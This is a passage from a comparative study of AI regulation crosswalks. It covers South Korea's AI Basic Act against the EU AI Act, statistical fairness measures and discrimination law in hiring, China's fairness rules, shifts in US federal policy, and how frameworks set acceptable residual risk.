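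Later British cases support part of the prediction. In 2001, in a case about a bank's loan terms, the House of Lords interpreted good faith as fair and open dealing, without anything like the German system, and so moved the British rule away from the German one. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice, which then had authority over both countries, gave the directive a common test: whether a trader who dealt fairly with consumers could reasonably assume that they would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. This brought the British rule partly back towards the German one. The UK Supreme Court applied the common test in 2015, when it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park.

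### Does transplanted law work worse?

All these writers argue from examples they were free to choose. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard instead used statistics to compare 49 countries. They rated each country's legal institutions by combining scores for the effectiveness of its courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts. They also recorded whether each country had developed its legal order internally or received it from abroad. If a country had received its law, they considered whether it had adapted that law to local conditions or its people already knew the law's basic principles.

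How a country received its law predicted the quality of its institutions better than whether the law was English, French, German or Scandinavian. Countries that imported law without adapting it or knowing its principles had weaker institutions than the others. So differences between a borrowed rule and the original may be a sign that the borrowing worked, and word-for-word copying may be more of a concern.

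The study offers little evidence about any single rule. It covers whole legal systems, many of them imported under colonial rule or in the nineteenth century, and its scores measure how well institutions work, not whether "good faith" kept its meaning. It also relies on a judgment about which countries had been receptive. Countries with capable institutions may already have been better at adapting foreign law, in which case adaptation would be partly an effect of good institutions rather than a cause.

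### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows a more direct test because its drafters borrowed from the EU. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how they did it. In 2021 Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the Ministry of Science and ICT against following the EU, and later helped to draft proposals for amending the Act. Park covers the legal texts in detail, but writes about the ministry's motives as a critic.

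South Korean lawmakers merged nineteen bills into one in November 2024 and replaced the term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI", a term they knew from a Canadian bill. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, less than two weeks after the Korean one passed. According to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The list includes energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans, public services and the assessment of school pupils. Much of it overlaps with the EU's high-risk list, which also includes border control and the courts.

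A crosswalk would almost certainly put Korea's "high-impact" next to the EU's "high-risk". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares the two categories, but notes that Korea's classification is simpler than the EU's four levels of risk. The differences are larger under the ministry's January 2026 guidelines.

| | Korea: high-impact AI | EU: high-risk AI |
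|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | Fully automated hiring, under the ministry's guideline | Includes CV-sorting software, even if a person makes the final choice |
| Who has duties | Companies that develop or supply AI | Companies that supply AI and organisations that use it |
| Whom the duties mainly protect | "Users", including companies that buy AI | People whom the system affects |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Suppliers "shall endeavor" to make one | Public bodies and some companies must make one |
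| Banned practices in the same law | None | Nine |
| Highest fine for breaching these duties | 30 million won (about $20,000) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, but the ministry is not yet imposing fines | Rules for hiring and credit apply from December 2027 |

Several duties in Article 34 of the Korean Act are similar to those in the European law. A company that provides high-impact AI needs a plan for managing risks, a plan for explaining results as far as is technically feasible, human oversight, and records of what it has done. The company also needs a plan to protect users, and the two laws differ on this duty.

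Park explains the difference with hiring software. Suppose a developer sells a fully automated hiring program to a reseller, which sells it to a supermarket chain, which uses it to reject an applicant for a cashier job. Under the EU Act, the developer and the supermarket chain have duties intended to protect the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's reading, the developer and the reseller have duties, and the "user" they must protect is the supermarket chain. They have to tell the chain that the product runs on AI, which it presumably already knew, but nobody has to tell the applicant. Only the provision on assessing effects on people's fundamental rights is clearly about the applicant, and it requires companies only to try to make that assessment.

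The Korean Act divides companies into those that develop AI and those that use a developer's AI to provide products or services. The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these roles "do not correlate" with the EU's. The supermarket chain is a "deployer" in Europe, meaning an organisation that uses AI in its work, but the ministry's guideline makes it a protected user in Korea. A crosswalk could easily match deployers with the second Korean group, which would assign duties to the wrong company.

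A lender that builds its own software falls into another gap. The lawyer Kang Ji-won said at a seminar that such a lender might argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell borrowers that software assessed them (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, ZDNet Korea). Kang said the law should rule out this argument, but did not say that it would succeed.

Even the scope of "high-impact" is unsettled. The ministry said in January that few current uses qualified apart from highly automated cars. By September, 117 of the 461 online queries to its help desk were about what counted as high-impact, according to 조's Electronic Times report, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). A law professor told the newspaper that the meaning of "significant impact" could vary with one's point of view. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that amendments that took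 effect on 21 July dealt with matters such as public bodies' use of AI, and that industry was still questioning the criteria.

Korean and EU penalties differ in more than their maximum amounts. The Korean ministry can fine a company for failing to give notice, failing to appoint a local representative or ignoring an order, according to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, a legal publisher's guide. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year and to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or violations of human rights. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* contrasts the Korean maximum with EU fines of up to 7% of turnover. That figure applies to banned practices and not to most breaches of the high-risk rules, but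 for a large company the EU maximum is far higher than the Korean one in either case.

The supermarket chain could comply with the Korean Act while telling applicants nothing, but the same silence would breach the EU Act once its high-risk rules apply. The laws also differ in whom they protect. These differences may not show that Koreans care less about job applicants, because the Korean Act's stated purpose includes protecting human rights and dignity, and Park attributes its focus on users partly to drafting mistakes. But Park also says the ministry exempted deployers because officials wanted to spare businesses across the economy the burden of regulation. If so, they gave that burden more weight than applicants' interest in these protections, and a row that matched "high-impact" with "high-risk" without mentioning this would probably hide a disagreement about values.

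Zweigert and Kötz would insist on checking Korea's other laws before reaching that verdict. Since March 2024, Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has given people the right to refuse certain fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation of them. The rejected cashier may have some protection that would not appear in a comparison of the two AI laws. The difference remains, because an applicant who does not know that software made the decision is unlikely to ask for an explanation.

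### Which theory fits Korea?

The borrowing went much as Watson would expect. The EU wanted one set of rules for its single market. Korea had no such market to unify, but its lawmakers adopted much of the European structure. Park thinks the ministry wanted a law quickly and saw a chance to extend its authority.

The case of the word "user" seems closer to Legrand's theory. The part of the ministry that handles AI grew out of telecommunications regulation, where protecting users makes sense because a customer may depend on a single network. Park suspects that officials carried this way of thinking into AI. A supermarket chain that buys hiring software does not depend on its supplier in the same way and can protect itself by contract.

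But one ministry's habits do not represent the culture of a whole country. Civil-society groups in Korea campaigned for EU-style bans, and the National Human Rights Commission largely took their side. Park reports that a presidential council has since told the ministry to amend the Act. Koreans disagreed about whom the law should protect, and the ministry's view prevailed for the time being. Kahn-Freund's emphasis on political power explains this better than a theory of national cultures does, although officials' professional habits clearly affected how they used that power.

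Teubner's prediction of new differences also holds, at least for the legal texts. Rules that began as a milder version of the EU's now require software developers to protect their business customers. Early signs suggest that companies are reacting in ways the Act does not require. In 김's report, Kang says that some are considering a "medium-risk" category of their own for services that could harm consumers but may not count as high-impact. It is too early to know whether such reactions will change the law. The Act has been in force for less than a year, and companies have little reason to fear fines because the ministry has promised not to impose them.

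### Where a crosswalk differs from a transplant

The debate about legal transplants partly applies to crosswalks. Korean lawmakers read foreign texts and then wrote a new law, while people who compile a crosswalk only assert that two existing rules correspond.

Watson showed that societies copy each other's rules easily. That is a reason to expect similarity between copied rules, but not between rules drafted separately, and crosswalks seldom record which rows have a common source. The shared OECD definition of an AI system is a better candidate for a close match than two independently written principles of fairness.

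Legrand's point about meaning applies fully to crosswalks, because it concerns how people read a rule, not how the rule entered their legal system. Teubner's point applies only in part. His irritant works by forcing lawyers to fit a foreign rule into their own law, and a row in a crosswalk doesn't force them to do that. But if a regulator finds an empty cell in its own column and fills the gap in its rules with another country's wording, the crosswalk has led to a transplant, and the borrowed words may soon mean something different.

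Crosswalks also have no court to settle differences in interpretation. When British and German readings of good faith diverged, the Court of Justice could give judges in both countries a common test. Even the European Commission's adequacy decisions on foreign data protection can be challenged in court. But if an American company and a Korean regulator read the same row of a crosswalk differently, no judge can decide which reading is right.

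## Do fairness rules in the same row require the same thing?

Fairness is a good topic for testing whether two entries in the same row match, because statisticians have turned several ideas of fairness into exact measures. An employer can apply each measure to the same applicants and see whether the results agree.

Suppose the hiring software from Ohio and Germany sorts applicants for warehouse jobs. One hundred people from each of two ethnic groups apply, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B are qualified. The software makes no mistakes, so it selects exactly the qualified applicants. Its impact ratio, group B's selection rate divided by group A's, is 0.67. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

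The employer could reach 0.8 by selecting 48 people from group B, but only 40 are qualified, so eight would be unqualified. Group B's unqualified applicants would then have a 13% chance of selection (8 of 60), while group A's would have none. The employer could instead cut group A's number to 50 by rejecting ten qualified people. With exactly 100 jobs to fill, the employer could select 55 people from group A and 45 from group B, rejecting five qualified people from group A and selecting five unqualified people from group B. Each change improves the ratio but treats equally qualified people differently according to their group.

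### Selection parity, equal error rates and calibration

Selection parity means the software selects the same share of each group. The four-fifths rule is a looser version that allows a gap of up to a fifth.

Equal error rates means that the software has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for group A and group B. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it selects, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants it rejects.

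Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. If the software gives some applicants a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% of those applicants in each group should turn out to be qualified. For software that only answers yes or no, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, which means that the share of selected applicants who are qualified is the same in each group.

The perfect selector has equal error rates and equal precision but not selection parity. Real software makes mistakes, and when it does, equal error rates and equal precision also conflict. The table adds two imperfect selectors that both reject 20% of the qualified applicants in each group.

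| Selector | Selected (A, B) | Impact ratio | False positive rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60, 40 | 0.67 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Perfect, plus eight from B | 60, 48 | 0.80 | 0%, 13% | 100%, 83% |
| Imperfect, equal precision | 60, 40 | 0.67 | 30%, 13% | 80%, 80% |
| Imperfect, equal error rates | 60, 50 | 0.83 | 30%, 30% | 80%, 64% |

The conflict first drew wide attention in criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In one Florida county, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right, because ProPublica measured error rates and the company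 measured something close to precision.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is qualified (or, for COMPAS, that reoffends), then:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

The number of unqualified people selected is the false positive rate times the number of unqualified applicants. The number of qualified people selected is the number of qualified applicants times one minus the false negative rate. Precision fixes the ratio between these two numbers, and rearranging gives the formula.

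For the imperfect selector with equal precision, the last two terms are 0.25 and 0.8 in both groups. But p ÷ (1 − p) is 1.5 in group A and 0.67 in group B, so the false positive rates have to be 30% in group A and 13% in group B. As long as the base rates differ and the software produces false positives, no adjustment can make precision and both error rates equal across the groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They wanted scores to be calibrated, and they also wanted the average score of qualified people to be the same in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and call the average for unqualified people x and for qualified people y. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to its number of qualified people, which gives one equation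 for each group:

- Group A: 40x + 60y = 60
- Group B: 60x + 40y = 40

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and imperfect scores could satisfy them. The paper also proves that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

### The value judgement behind each measure

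The mathematics does not show which measure to give up. The choice depends partly on whether the 60 and the 40 are reliable. Suppose "qualified" means having two years' warehouse experience, and local warehouses refused for decades to hire people from group B. The perfect selector then puts new applicants from group B at a disadvantage because of those refusals. People who favour selection parity often have such cases in mind, or they think groups should share good jobs more evenly whatever the cause of the gap.

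Equal error rates appeal more to someone who accepts the definition of "qualified". They rest on the idea that equally qualified people deserve equal chances, and that neither group should bear more of the software's mistakes. Which mistakes matter most depends on the use, since a false positive from COMPAS can keep a harmless person in jail, while a false positive in hiring gives someone a job.

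Calibration matters most to people who rely on the scores. A manager who sees "70%" should not have to know an applicant's ethnicity to interpret it. Calibration also protects the people selected. If the employer takes eight unqualified people from group B, colleagues who know about the policy have a reason to doubt the other 40.

Meeting any of these measures can also leave everyone else worse off. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson, Feller and colleagues (2017) studied decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. They found that the policy that best protects the public applies one risk threshold to everyone, while meeting several common measures of group fairness requires different thresholds by race. Judges who adopted such a measure would have to release more defendants who are dangerous or detain more who are not. Deciding how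 much of this harm to accept for equality between groups is also a value judgement.

The definition of "bias" can settle the question unnoticed. The AI Act does not define the word, as *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) points out. The paper borrows a European Commission definition from 2021: "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". The perfect selector makes no errors, so by this definition it has no bias. A supporter of selection parity would reply that the bias lies in the difference between the 60 and the 40.

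### What American and European law require

Discrimination law in the United States and Europe adopts none of these measures outright. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect, which is known as disparate impact. In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines also allow for exceptions, since a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

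An employer whose test has a disparate impact can defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can then win only by identifying a practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. The perfect selector would trigger the warning at 0.67, but the employer would probably win if "qualified" really meant able to do the work.

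New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on public disclosure. Before using software that largely decides whom to hire or promote, an employer must have an independent audit from the past year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, ethnicity, and the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer with the perfect selector could publish 0.67 and keep using it. The auditor also doesn't have to check who was qualified, so an employer that picked 60 people at random from each group would get a perfect ratio of 1.

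EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Meding notes that even direct discrimination in the EU requires no intention to do wrong. The nearest American claim, disparate treatment, requires a discriminatory motive.

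EU law has no fixed threshold like the 0.8 in the four-fifths rule. In the Seymour-Smith case, women challenged a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985 about 77% of men and 69% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice doubted that these figures alone were enough to require a justification, but said that a smaller gap could be enough if it lasted for a long time. The House of Lords applied this in 2000, and a majority found that the gap did need justifying. The judges then accepted the government's justification.

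*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, generalises from cases like this. European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be to count and what evidence to accept, so a developer cannot write a legal threshold into the software. The paper still proposes a standard statistic to give judges a common starting point. The statistic compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, among people who are alike in respects that legitimately matter.

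In the warehouse example, group B makes up 60% of the rejections but only 40% of the selections. This disparity disappears when we compare only people with the same qualifications. The statistic therefore can't settle whether the selector is fair, because someone still has to decide whether the qualification is a legitimate reason for the difference. Under EU law, a judge ultimately makes that decision.

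The two systems are closer here than their wording suggests. In both, the perfect selector would probably need a defence and would probably have one. Both also restrict the obvious fix, which is to lower the pass mark for group B. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. In 2000, the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that preferred less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex for university posts. In either system, an employer who wanted to improve the ratio would do better to change the test for everyone. Zweigert and Kötz would recognise this as different rules solving the same problem with a similar result.

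Some cases still come out differently. New York's auditors, for instance, have to calculate a separate ratio for Black women. According to Meding, it is still an open question whether the Court of Justice recognises discrimination that appears only when two characteristics are combined. Software that selected Black men and white women at normal rates but few Black women would look bad in a New York audit, while an applicant in Germany might struggle to make the same complaint under EU law.

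### The AI Act regulates a different part of the problem

A compliance officer who started from NIST's fairness row would reach the AI Act but none of this European case law. From December 2027, Article 10, the Act's main provision on bias, will require developers of high-risk hiring software to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. Under strict conditions, the Act lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias.

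Meding finds that the Act regulates the inputs to high-risk systems more than their outputs. The Act includes some duties to monitor outputs, but Meding describes the rules as partly inconsistent and doubts that companies could compute everything the rules seem to require. Article 10 contains no impact ratio, error rate or test of justification. It relies on the older discrimination law for the test of justification, which is needed to determine which outcomes are unlawful.

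| Rule | What it covers | Fixed number | The perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| US four-fifths rule | Selection rates | 0.8, as a warning | Sets off the warning; the employer can defend the test |
| New York City audit law | Selection rates, by sex, ethnicity and both | None | The employer publishes 0.67 |
| EU indirect discrimination | Disadvantage to a group, and the reason for it | None | The employer probably has to justify the test |
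| AI Act, Article 10 | Mainly the developer's data | None | The developer checks the data for bias |

The company from Ohio could therefore do all the data work in Article 10 and still sell software that gets its German customers sued. For example, the data could be representative, but the software could give extra points for an unbroken work history, which fewer women have. A rejected applicant could argue that the employer didn't need that criterion, and the employer would have to justify it. A row that matches "fair" only with the AI Act covers the developer's duties but leaves out the law that applies to the software's results. Overlooking that law is probably the most expensive mistake a reader who trusts the row could make, but the omission is not itself a hidden disagreement about values, because both laws are European and are meant to work together.

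### What counts as fairness in China

Even the subject matter of "fairness" starts to change when a comparison goes beyond the United States and Europe. In *The Anatomy of AI Rules*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) compared 11 sets of AI rules from seven jurisdictions for the Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation. They sorted every provision into 74 types of requirement and assigned each type to one of the OECD's five AI principles.

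Fritz and Giardini (2024) report in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* that only three of 74 requirements appear in all seven jurisdictions: non-discrimination, data protection and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appear in only one or two jurisdictions. Even the non-discrimination requirement varies, since some governments give people a right to contest discriminatory results while others prohibit discriminatory systems.

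Fritz and Giardini (2024) report in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* that China devotes more than 30% of its requirements to the principle that covers fairness, the largest share of any jurisdiction. In an article for ProMarket, they put the EU's share at 15%. Under this principle, China and the EU both have rules on non-discrimination and data protection, but China also has rules on content moderation, while the EU has rules on human oversight.

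The percentages count every requirement equally, whether it is a ban or a minor reporting duty, so they don't show that China cares twice as much about fairness. They also depend on how Giardini and Fritz (2024) sorted the requirements. After the OECD revised its principles in May 2024, *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* moved the requirements on risk from safety to accountability. Accountability's share of all requirements rose by 8 points to 32%, although no government had changed its rules. The study is itself a crosswalk with the OECD principles as its anchor document, so its percentages partly depend on that anchor.

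The individual rules are better evidence. China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. A hotel-booking app that charges some loyal customers more because they never compare prices may breach the pricing rule, even if those customers come equally from every ethnic group. EU discrimination law covers listed characteristics such as sex and ethnic origin, but not loyalty to an app. EU consumer law requires sellers to tell customers when software has personalised a price, but sellers that do so can generally still charge that price.

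So the app satisfies the EU's non-discrimination rules but breaches China's, partly because the two protect against different things. Chinese regulators wanted to stop companies from exploiting what they know about individual customers, while European discrimination law protects people from disadvantages connected with characteristics such as ethnicity. A crosswalk row that matched "non-discrimination" in the two systems without comment would hide that difference.

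Content moderation shows a wider gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, found that China's draft rules on generative AI included protections for privacy, transparency and redress that resembled principles usually promoted as supporting democratic values. The draft also required generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values", and the final rules of 2023 kept a duty to uphold them. A chatbot that never insulted an ethnic group but frankly described the Communist Party's failures would follow the Chinese rule on discrimination and break the one on content.

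The study places fairness under the OECD principle now called "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Filing Chinese content moderation under that heading makes sense as a way to organise rules by topic, but it would be badly misleading as a statement about shared values. Giardini and Fritz make no such statement, and they describe the differences at length, so their comparison reveals the disagreement that the row alone would hide.

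### The change in US federal policy

American policy has also changed since NIST wrote its fairness row. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025.

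The order's fairness argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, which wrongs people who should be judged as individuals. Supporters of the order object to decisions like selecting 48 people from group B. Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that neutral tests can keep people out of jobs for no good reason, and that the business necessity defence already protects tests that have a good reason behind them. The two sides disagree about whether an unintended unequal result needs any justification.

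An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue under it. In 2024 a federal court in California let a rejected applicant pursue a disparate-impact claim against Workday, a company that sells hiring software. States can also make their own rules, as Colorado has done for AI. A crosswalk comparing the text of Title VII with the EU directives would look the same today as in 2024, although the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the part of Title VII that most resembles EU law.

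In July 2025 Trump signed another order, on "woke AI", which requires large language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among that ideology's concepts. NIST's AI RMF instead uses similar concepts in its guidance. It tells organisations to manage systemic bias and bias from people's mental shortcuts, and adds that both can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent.

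Suppose an agency buys a chatbot that helps managers write job advertisements, and the developer instructs it to warn managers about wording that might put women off because of unconscious bias. This would be a sensible way to manage bias under the AI RMF, but an official applying the order might regard the instruction itself as biased. Both texts support unbiased AI, so a crosswalk could easily put them in the same row.

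### Where the revision of the AI RMF stands

On the day Trump signed the order on "woke AI", the White House published its AI Action Plan, which directed NIST to revise its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework now opens with a notice about the plan. In August 2026, more than a year later, the notice still described the revised version as in progress, and version 1.0 remained on the site.

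Federal terminology has changed faster. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By the next day, NIST's main page on the subject was titled *Super intelligence*, though it still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. A find-and-replace can update a crosswalk for this kind of change, but changes to what NIST means by fairness would be harder to see.

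The instruction most clearly affects the AI RMF category under which organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Removing this category from NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which maps the AI RMF to a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, would delete a row whose ISO cell is already blank. In the crosswalk with Singapore, removing it would leave the data and bias checks listed beside it without their American counterpart, although Singapore would still recommend them and other parts of the AI RMF might still cover some of the same work.

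NIST could delete "equity" from its definition of fairness but keep the heading "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed". The row in the January 2023 crosswalk would then read as it does now, but its American entry would have a narrower meaning. Tables that name version 1.0 would still be accurate about that version, but they would mislead a foreign company trying to find out what the US government currently recommends.

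The other entries in that row are also out of date. The OECD dropped the heading quoted there, "Human-centered values and fairness", in its 2024 update. Giardini and Fritz report that the update moved "non-discrimination and equality" to the front of the OECD's list of values and added a passage on misinformation. The list in the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* also includes diversity and social justice. The OECD added the passage on misinformation about a year before the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF. The EU entry describes a draft of the AI Act, and according to Meding, legislators added various non-discrimination provisions during the negotiations.

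### Is the fairness row false, or only vague?

A defender of the crosswalk could accept all of this and still deny that the row is false. The AI RMF deliberately leaves the choice of measure open. NIST writes that analysis can measure a trade-off but cannot settle how to resolve it, because that depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". It also warns that balancing predictions across demographic groups is not enough, since the system can still be inaccessible to disabled people. On this view, placing "fair" beside "non-discrimination" means only that both texts raise a question that somebody has to answer for each system.

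The impossibility results support this reply. If no imperfect selector can satisfy every fairness measure, a framework that imposed one measure on hiring, bail and cancer screening alike would be wrong in many cases. European law leaves the choice of measure open for much the same reason. Since both texts in the row say little about which measure to use, a row that also says little about it is accurate.

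But the two texts leave the choice to different people. Under the AI RMF, the organisation that builds or uses the software chooses the measure and the threshold, and nothing stops it from choosing after seeing the results. Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which users pick whichever measure makes their system look fair. The seller of the imperfect selector with equal precision could advertise that its precision is 80% for both groups and leave out the impact ratio of 0.67. Under EU law, the employer can choose a measure for its own tests, but a rejected applicant can ask a court to look at the result.

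Suppose that rewarding an unbroken work history makes the software's predictions slightly more accurate but lowers women's selection rate to 85% of men's. The employer could reasonably follow the AI RMF by measuring the gap, consulting its staff, recording the trade-off and deciding that the accuracy is worth it. A German court could find that the employer had a legitimate aim but did not need the criterion, because it could have achieved that aim almost as well without it. The system would then satisfy one entry and breach the law behind the other, because the employer gave its own convenience more weight than the court would allow. The row does not mention this difference, so it meets the test for a hidden disagreement, although an American court applying Title VII might well agree with the German one.

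Vagueness is an even weaker defence where people disagree about whether unequal results matter at all. An official who supports the order of April 2025 and a judge in Luxembourg could both endorse the words "fair" and "non-discrimination". If the perfect selector rejected 60 people from group B and 40 from group A, the judge would ask whether the test was necessary, while the official would ask only whether the employer had treated anyone differently because of their race.

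## Do rules on acceptable risk accept the same risks?

Under the AI RMF, the organisation that builds or uses hiring software chooses its own measure of fairness, and a similar choice arises over safety. Almost any useful system carries some residual risk, the chance of harm that remains after its developer has taken precautions. Somebody has to decide when that risk is small enough, and the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act handle this decision differently.

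### Who sets the limit

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the AI RMF, says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations should follow any limits that the law or their industry already sets. Where there are none, "organizations should define reasonable risk tolerance". The word "reasonable" rules out some answers, and NIST adds that development and deployment should stop if, for example, severe harm is already occurring. Within these constraints, managers decide how much risk to accept. Elsewhere, the framework recommends showing that a system's remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". NIST does not clearly ask for more once a system is under that limit, and it warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources.

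ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't set the limit itself. An auditor checks that the criteria exist and that the organisation uses them. The Microsoft crosswalk that NIST hosts correctly pairs this clause with the AI RMF item on documenting risk tolerances, because both texts leave the limit to the organisation. Japan's Guidelines also leave it to the organisation, so "No differences noted" on risk tolerance did not hide a disagreement about values.

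Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The developer must also eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". The article does not specify who decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. In practice the developer decides first, and public authorities and courts can disagree later.

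| Framework | Key words | Who sets the limit | Must a developer reduce a risk that is already within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | "does not prescribe risk tolerance" | The organisation, within existing law | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's own risk criteria | The organisation, within existing law | No |
| AI Act, Article 9 | "judged to be acceptable"; "in as far as technically feasible" | The developer first, but authorities and courts can overrule it | Apparently yes, if a better design is feasible |

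### A safeguard that costs €40 million

Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. The software serves 100,000 people. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering a lasting injury because the software ranks a serious call too low. A redesign would cost €40 million and cut that chance to 1 in 100,000.

- Expected injuries with the present design: 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10
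- Expected injuries with the redesign: 100,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1
- Injuries averted: 9

If the company values each injury at €1 million, the redesign brings a benefit of €9 million, and a plain cost–benefit test would not require the company to spend more than that. Many safety engineers use a stricter test, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" means more than three times the benefit, the limit is €27 million. The redesign costs more than that, so the company may keep the present design and accept the nine injuries the redesign would prevent.

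A test of technical feasibility gives the opposite result. The company has to build the safer version because its engineers know how to.

A company following the AI RMF might never do this calculation. If its managers had set a tolerance of 1 in 5,000 and could defend that as reasonable, the current design would already be well within it.

The cost-based test is not necessarily lenient. With a disproportion factor of 5 instead of 3, the limit would be €45 million and the company would have to pay. It would also have to pay if the factor stayed at 3 but each injury counted for €1.5 million. Engineers can estimate the chance of injury, but they cannot measure the right factor or the value of an injury.

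The feasibility test uses neither number, but it has no obvious stopping point. Suppose a second redesign, also costing €40 million, would cut the chance of injury to 1 in a million. It would prevent 0.9 injuries, at about €44 million each. A strict reading of the test would require this redesign too. The company would probably pass the cost on to ambulance services, which might then have less to spend on ambulances.

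If a crosswalk put the AI RMF's risk tolerance beside Article 9 without comment, the company's present design could satisfy the AI RMF but, on a strict reading, breach Article 9. The two would differ on how much the company's money counts against the callers' safety, which is a question of value, so the row would meet the test for a hidden disagreement. But this depends on whether EU law excludes cost, which manufacturers and regulators have already disputed for medical devices.

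### The precedent of medical devices

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The 2007 edition set out a process for manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and evaluate what remained. It "does not specify acceptable risk. That decision is left to the manufacturer." Manufacturers who followed a European edition with the same core text were presumed to conform to the EU's medical device directives.

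In October 2010 a regular review confirmed the international standard by a broad majority. A month later the European Commission formally objected to the use of the European edition, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). The European standards body CEN responded in July 2012 with a new edition that kept the core text unchanged but revised the annexes on how the standard related to EU law.

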